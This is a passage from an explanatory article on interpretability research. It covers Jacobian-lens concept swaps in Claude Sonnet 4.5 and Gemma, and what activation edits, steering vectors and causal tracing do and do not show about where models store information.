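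In a more specific test, Sonnet 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending on which result it replaced, so the edit can't simply have pushed the model towards one output. Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the model apparently does the first addition without using the lens directions for these numbers.

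Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens with directions computed from average activations. For each unspoken concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split this difference into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the expected answer on 61% of 90 prompts, about the same as the 60% for the lens directions. Swapping the remainder succeeded on 28%, but this fell to 6% when they also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values. Much of the remainder's effect therefore seems to depend on later layers converting it back into lens directions.

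### One edit for several questions

A reusable direction should work for any question about the concept. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes applying the same swap, from France to China, to four prompts. The answers about the capital, language, continent and currency became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

In the full test, Gurnee and colleagues used 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps for each question. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, the results differed greatly between categories:

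| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens reading, partly because small coordinates in the formula produce a small edit. Stronger edits help, but Nanda notes that a lens direction only approximates the direction the model uses, so a stronger edit also adds more error. This error matters less when the lens is used only for reading.

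### When the text stays Spanish

The same information can affect a model's output by more than one route. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and a question, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations at the question. When the question was which language the passage was in, the model's answer was French. Its answer for a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the word for hello changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour".

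But when instructed to continue the passage, the model carried on in fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Results were similar across eight passages, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks. The direction that changes the model's statements about a language is evidently not enough to change the language it writes in.

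The edit did not change the activations at the passage, so the model could still use plenty of evidence that the text was Spanish when continuing it. A second experiment made the swap at every position. The model read text with lines of roughly equal length, and the edit replaced line lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties. In one case, this changed the model's answer about the length from 46 to 65, but not where it broke the line when continuing the text. The unchanged line break is weaker evidence of a separate route than it seems, because no numbers appeared in the lens during the continuation, so there was probably very little for the swap to exchange.

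Editing along a direction tested on questions may fail on another task that uses the same information. Changing the language of the continuation would need a different edit.

### Concepts the lens can't name

The lens has one direction per token, so it has none for a name or word that the model splits into several tokens. A reading may show "phot" when the concept is photosynthesis. Swapping the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the model's answer about a composer's nationality.

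Gurnee and colleagues tried to fill this gap with the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that stopped just before the word, and averaged the model's activations at that point. They subtracted the average for the other words and adjusted for how much the activations usually vary in each direction. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven using the resulting directions changed "Russian" to "German". Across 112 pairs, swaps with the template lens worked about as well for long names as for short ones, while the ordinary lens did much worse on long names.

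The new directions come from differences between activations, not from derivatives, so they lack the Jacobian lens's direct link to causal effects. Like the tuned lens, they sometimes show the final answer before the intermediate step. Each word also takes a few hundred forward passes.

The Jacobian lens also gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude's layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is because the model hasn't yet formed concepts it could put into words or because the averaged derivative is too crude so far from the output.

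An activation can also be described as a sum of lens directions in more than one way, because there are more directions than dimensions. Researchers usually allow at most 25 directions with positive coefficients, which makes the description easier to read but leaves some ambiguity. A swap avoids this problem by using only two directions, but its coordinates still depend on which two the researcher chooses.

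### Swaps in an open model

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested similar edits on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers. Each prompt contained five worked examples followed by a word. They changed the activation only at that word's token position and in only one layer, removing its component along the old word's direction and adding twice that amount along the new word's direction. The table shows how often the model gave the answer for the new word.

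| Task | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Whole activation copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 2% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 16% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | 0% | 6% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 7% | 88% |

The last column comes from activation patching with a prompt that contains the new word, so it shows roughly the best an edit at a single position can do. The logit-lens figures are from the layer where the Jacobian lens did best for the first two tasks, and from the logit lens's own best layer for the other two. Random edits of the same size as the Jacobian-lens swaps succeeded at most 1% of the time.

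The results for countries and products support the original findings, especially since the swap moved the activation by only 1% to 5% of its length. The swap failed on antonyms and translation, but copying the activation worked, so the activation there contained the necessary information and the lens failed to identify the word. At layer 4 the lens ranked the word only about 200th, whereas it ranked countries first or second. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging removes much of the effect of such words, because it varies with the context. This agrees with the formula of Ostrow and colleagues, in which a direction with inconsistent effects across texts has a low r_text. It also suggests checking, before a swap, whether the lens shows the old word at its own position.

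### Choosing where to edit

Zahedi and colleagues also used questions with an unstated step, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Swapping Texas for California at the word "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. With a strength of four instead of two, swaps succeeded in 92% of 40 pairs of American cities and 98% of pairs from other countries. Swaps made with the logit lens succeeded in 38% and 25%. Swapping the city's name (Dallas for Oakland) was less effective than swapping the state.

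The lens also shows Texas at the last word of the prompt, from layer 23 onwards. Swaps at that position succeeded at most 8% of the time for American cities and at most 22% for the others, and on the Dallas question the model answered "California". The position of a swap therefore matters as much as its direction, and a clear reading at a position doesn't mean a swap there will work.

Swaps at the city's position worked best at layers 18 to 21. From layer 25 on, even copying the whole activation at that position had no effect on the American questions, because the information needed to answer them had already reached the last position.

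The results reversed when Zahedi and colleagues tried to set the next word directly. They added a token's direction, scaled to the same length as the activation, to the activation at the last position. The logit lens's direction made the chosen word the top prediction in at least 90% of cases from layer 6, 7 or 8, depending on the task. The Jacobian lens's direction reached this level only from layers 22 to 30. They explain that the residual stream can carry the logit lens's direction almost unchanged to the output, while the Jacobian lens finds directions that later layers usually turn into the word.

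The size of the edit may also contribute, since a push equal in length to the activation is far larger than the small changes a derivative describes. The lens also averages over effects on later words, which this test doesn't count. Still, the simpler method was better at getting this model to produce a given token next.

### Replications and disputed layers

Nanda replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and found the evidence from swaps especially convincing. The Jacobian computed by *JLence*, an independent implementation for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, matched the effects of small changes to the activations to within about 1% to 2%. This is evidence that the derivatives were calculated correctly, but not that any edit will succeed.

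The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more critical in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, where one of his objections is that the logit lens already captures much of what the new method finds. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper and call the logit lens very useful in practice. The difference between the two methods may be small for reading late layers, but it is large for swapping facts, both in the paper's experiments on Claude and in the tests on Gemma.

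Hoel also disputes the division of the network into early, middle and late layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the geometry of the lens directions changes sharply about a third of the way through and again near the end, and Gurnee and colleagues make most of their edits between these points. Hoel cites an analysis in which someone at the company Prime Intellect, apparently using Anthropic's code, found no such sharp division in a range of open models. He cautions that these results are early and not an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues had already acknowledged that the change is more gradual in some models, and that showing only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is.

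Swaps don't require sharp boundaries. Zahedi and colleagues tried every layer in Gemma and found that swaps worked within a few middle layers. But if the boundaries differ between models, researchers can't assume that the range that works in Claude will work elsewhere, and they will have to search for the right layers in each new model.

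## What a successful edit does and does not show

Suppose a researcher ranks the units of a hidden layer with the class Jacobian, changes the top few, and the network switches to the target class. Since the researcher altered nothing else, the experiment shows that changing those units caused the new answer. It does not show that the network makes its decision in those units. That conclusion would also require evidence that similar edits to other units fail, and that the edited network reaches the target class the same way it does for a genuine input of that class.

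### How easy it is to reach a target

A hidden layer contains far more adjustable numbers than an editor needs to change one answer. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) measured how much output these numbers can control. He used gradients to optimise a change to the activations of the first few tokens, just after the layer that turns tokens into vectors. The target was a continuation of random tokens, so nothing in the text favoured it. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, changing one token's activations could exactly determine about 119 later tokens.

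These edits change all 2,048 activations in the token's vector, so they don't directly show that changing a few units is enough. But the length of text an edit could control grew in proportion to the number of activations it changed. Across eight models, controlling one output token required changing roughly 15 to 50 activations. Fort chose the activations at random when editing only part of a vector, and in one example, changing 25 of 1,024 was enough to make a model continue a simple sum with "turtle". A few dozen randomly chosen units may therefore be enough to produce one target token on one text.

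An edit is more constrained when it has to work on many texts. When Fort optimised one change to give eight different texts eight different continuations, the number of tokens it could control fell from about 124 to 17 per text. The neuron edits by Ernst and colleagues worked on questions not used to fit them, so having more adjustable numbers than needed is a poor explanation for their success. Other neurons might still have worked just as well.

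### Locating against editing

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where a fact appears to be stored. They located facts using causal tracing rather than gradients. This method adds noise to the words that name the subject, then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The main editing method, ROME, permanently changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer.

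"Does Localization Inform Editing?" compared the tracing effect with the success of the edit for 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edit, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Over the nine layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

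ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer but the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But this can't fully explain why tracing predicted edit success so poorly. Across five editing tasks and four methods, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and adding tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing was most informative for an artificial task that resembled it, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly when noise was added to the subject of the prompt.

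Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others have accumulated. If so, tracing would show where the model carries the information, but the best place to edit would depend on where a change has the most influence.

There is some evidence that gradients have the same limitation. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words in several steps instead of writing from left to right. Using activation times gradient, they located facts in the same place as with causal tracing, in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. Edits also worked best at that token and much less well after the subject, so locating the fact helped them choose a position. The best layers to edit overlapped with the located ones but did not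 match them, so Park and Jo chose the final layers by measuring the results of edits.

Where an edit is made can matter more when the edit has to last. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports on fine-tuning only selected parts of a model. Some methods selected components with a large direct effect on the answer's logit. These components put knowledge the model has already retrieved into the requested format. The resulting edits could fail when the question or answer took another format, and further training could bring the fact back. Edits were more robust when they targeted the components that retrieve the fact. Ranking units by the gradient of a logit may favor the first kind of component, so success in one format may be weak evidence that the underlying knowledge has changed.

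Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a case where the evidence for a location looked strong. An earlier method had used probes to pick the 16 of 1,024 attention heads in the chat model Alpaca-7B whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. Shifting each selected head's output by the average difference between its outputs for true and false answers made the model more truthful. The same edit on 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Across 16 random draws, the advantage of the selected heads was highly significant (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

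They then trained the edit itself to make truthful answers more likely. At the 16 probed heads, the trained edit worked about as well as training across all the heads, but trained edits at the same random heads were often just as good. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, 5 were enough on their own, and none of these had high probe accuracy.

The first comparison was misleading because it used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the edit. A head with low probe accuracy also tends to have a noisy average difference, so the random heads may have failed because the edit was bad. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit at a location is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. Monitoring a few heads to track truthfulness, for example, would require knowing that those heads are at least necessary for truthfulness.

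Their single-head result is less extreme than it sounds, because the edit writes to only the selected heads but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. A random head may therefore have carried information that other heads computed. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one model, and the probed heads still did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. Even so, the experiment shows that a comparison with random units can give the wrong result if the edit suits only the chosen units.

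### Activations the network never produces

Even if every edited unit takes a value that it has on some real input, no real input may produce that combination of values. Suppose that the activations of two units for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible, but copying the first unit's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that copying the values of single units will eventually produce activations outside the natural range, unless that range is a box aligned with the units. They also measured such departures for three common methods, including adding the difference between two averages.

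A departure from natural activations matters if it activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. In the small network, raising h4 from 1 to 5 makes B the predicted class by switching on u4. If h4 never exceeds 3 on real inputs, the edit succeeds through a unit that doesn't affect the network's output on any real input.

Grant and colleagues construct a similar case with an ordinary edit. Their network has four units that feed three ReLUs, and it classifies a state as A when the sum of the ReLU outputs is positive. They add the difference between the class averages to two class-B states, and the network then classifies both as A. Its answers alone don't show that one state changed class through a ReLU that also responds to real class-A inputs, while the other changed through a ReLU that is off for every natural state of either class.

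*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related problem for edits along a direction that combines several units. Suppose unit a varies with the input but has no outgoing connection, unit b can affect the output but is zero on every input, and unit c is the one that actually carries the input's effect to the output. Swapping activations along the direction that adds a and b can have the same effect as swapping c, because the swap transfers a's variation into b. One way to detect this is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap. In this example the effect would disappear, since b has no natural variation to copy.

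Some departures from natural states are harmless. A change in the Jacobian's null space alters no logit to first order, and if later layers use only the sign of a value, an unusual size makes no difference. Whether a departure is harmless depends partly on the claim the edit is meant to support. Grant and colleagues point out that a change with no effect on the answer can still alter intermediate units, which matters if the claim is about how those units work. A change can also be harmless in one context but not in another. In an extension of their example, a context value between 0.75 and 1 changed the edited answer from A to a third class, which no natural state produces in that range.

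*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steered activations almost surely differ from those any prompt produces. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so natural activations form a finite set of points in a continuous space. To match another prompt's activations, steered activations would have to land exactly on one of those points. For models with smooth activation functions, the paper shows that this has probability zero over the random starting weights, and that the probability stays zero after ordinary training. The proof covers steering vectors made from the difference between two average activations. If someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely diverge at the next.

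In tests on three small models, a search that tried every token in the vocabulary recovered the prompt that had produced a set of natural activations, but failed at the first token when the activations were steered.

The theorem is about exact matches, so it applies even to changes far too small to affect any answer. It doesn't establish how close a steered activation is to the nearest natural one, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. Because of the theorem, we can't assume that some prompt would produce the edited state, but it doesn't show that later layers treat that state differently.

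### Edits much larger than natural changes

The size of an effective edit gives more direct evidence. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave a Qwen and a Llama model prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. They then added a function vector at the last token to restore the task, which was changing verbs from present to past tense for Qwen and translating English into Spanish for Llama.

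For comparison, they copied the last token's activations from a prompt with correct examples, either only at the same layer or at that layer and every later one. The table shows each edit's effect on the right answer's margin, as a percentage of the effect of copying at that layer and every later one.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
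| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at full size | 54% | 82% |

At full size, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change, so they evidently did not work by recreating the activation the model has at that point when it performs the task.

Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model. They chose them because steering worked well there, so these ratios may not be typical. Copying a natural activation at one layer may also fail because later layers can still use the misleading examples at earlier positions. Effective edits can also be small, like the concept swaps that Zahedi and colleagues made in Gemma.

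In the same study, an edit did change information that the model went on to use. Shih and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They changed the model's internal representation of one part of the state, a bit that depended on the order of the moves, but left the written text alone. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the changed bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank.

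When the edited state was kept and the next move was changed, the model's answer changed to match. An edit that only pushed the output towards one answer would not do this. A function vector also produced the wanted next state in 64% of new cases in one version of the task, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions used to edit the bit. Two edits can therefore give similar results while changing mostly different dimensions.

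### Controls that make an edit more informative

The simplest control is to edit the same number of random units, with the same total size of change. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a paper on changing a model's default language, describes a test of this kind that applies the same edit rule to random sets of features as to the chosen ones. According to Wang and Veitch, if the edit to the chosen units was trained, the edit to the random units must be trained separately too.

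Random directions alone are also a weak comparison. In Llama, Shih and colleagues found that the function vector was far more effective than any other direction of the same length. In Qwen, the function vector under test reached 54% of the reference effect and a random direction only 17.5%, but three directions built from other activations, including another task's function vector, reached 61% to 67%.

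A researcher can judge whether an edit has a natural size by copying the whole layer from a real input of the target class. Copying part of a layer can have a larger effect than copying all of it. In the small network, suppose a class-B input has the activations (3, 4, 0, 1). Copying the whole layer raises B's margin over A by 4, from −1 to 3. Copying only h2 raises it by 6, because this leaves out the change in h1, which favours A.

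A larger effect does not by itself show that the units were chosen better. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to first order, the effects of separate parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In one small Qwen model, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a single direction in the last state before the output, and swapping along it moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole state. Training the direction to match the total effect, instead of rewarding a larger one, removed most of the excess. Gradient times difference can cause the same problem, because selecting only the highest scores leaves out the units that move the output the other way.

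Testing on held-out inputs guards against edits that fit only the examples used to make them. The tests should include new wordings and answer formats as well as new examples of the same kind. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends stating which inputs and which edits a claim covers, and giving a confidence interval for the result. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple bound on the number of tests is

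n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the permitted chance of being wrong. Measuring a success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 tests by this bound. The number has to be fixed in advance, because checking the results along the way and stopping at a good moment invalidates the interval. Asiaee also gives wider intervals that remain valid when researchers do this.

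Off-target measurements are most useful on inputs that the edit could plausibly harm. Hase and colleagues check similar subjects with the same true answer, such as Marseille after an edit to the country of Paris. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on changing weights to stop a model from reciting memorised text, describes a test that counts how many correct predictions the edit spoils on unrelated passages where the same next token is correct. The test adds 20 random contexts for comparison. For an edit towards a class, it makes sense to test inputs that belong to the class it suppresses, since the edit may have made that answer less likely on all inputs.

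The reverse edit starts from a real input of the target class and returns the chosen units to their values on the original input. If the network keeps its answer, it did not need those units' new values. In the small network, changing h1, h2 or h3 alone can turn A into B. Now take the real class-B input (1, 2, 0, 1) and reverse each change:

| Units returned to their original values | Logit of A | Logit of B | Answer |
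|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 2 | 5 | B |
| h1 | 4 | 5 | B |
| h2 | 2 | 3 | B |
| h1 and h2 | 4 | 3 | A |

Unit 3 did not affect the answer on this input because its activation was already zero. Reversing the change to unit 1 or unit 2 alone leaves the edit successful, but reversing both makes it fail. Reversing changes one at a time would therefore miss the importance of these two units, so it is worth reversing them in groups as well.

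### Turning an edited layer into a picture

With an image classifier, a person can also look at what an edit represents. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, connect the classifier to StyleGAN-XL, a network that generates an image from a vector of numbers called a style code. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate images from known style codes.
2. Run the classifier on them and record the activations of its last hidden layer, which has 2,048 units in ResNet-50.
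3. Fit a linear map from the activations to the style codes, using 5,000 images per class.
4. Edit the activations of an image, map them to a new style code and generate the corresponding picture.

Wehrheim and colleagues varied each unit between its lowest and highest observed values. In the resulting pictures, one unit changed the size of a mushroom's cap, and others changed the length of a dog's legs or the size of its ears. They then ran the classifier on the new pictures to see whether its prediction had changed. Some units shifted the probability of a dog breed by more than 0.15 on average, and a few did so for several breeds. No single unit shifted the probability of Border Collie by that much.

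Edits toward a chosen class use gradient descent to raise the target class's logit and lower the original class's logit, which has a weight of 0.6. In ResNet-50, only a linear layer follows the edited units, so this part of the gradient is always the target's row of the Jacobian J minus 0.6 times the original class's row. Another term in the objective keeps the new style code similar to the old one.

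The search stops when the classifier assigns the generated picture to the target class, or after 2,000 steps. Reaching the target class this way is a stricter test than overwriting the activations and reading the logits, because it requires an actual image that the classifier assigns to that class. In an edit from a pug to a Chihuahua, the ears grew steadily from picture to picture, but the class probability changed abruptly between two pictures that looked almost the same. The pictures can therefore show which features change along the path, but a person may not be able to see what changed the classification.

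Wehrheim and colleagues used only generated images, and their method doesn't yet work for vision transformers. The generator may also produce a realistic dog from activations that no photograph would cause. To check, a researcher can run the classifier on the picture and compare the resulting activations with the edited ones. If they differ greatly, the picture doesn't reliably show the edit's effect.
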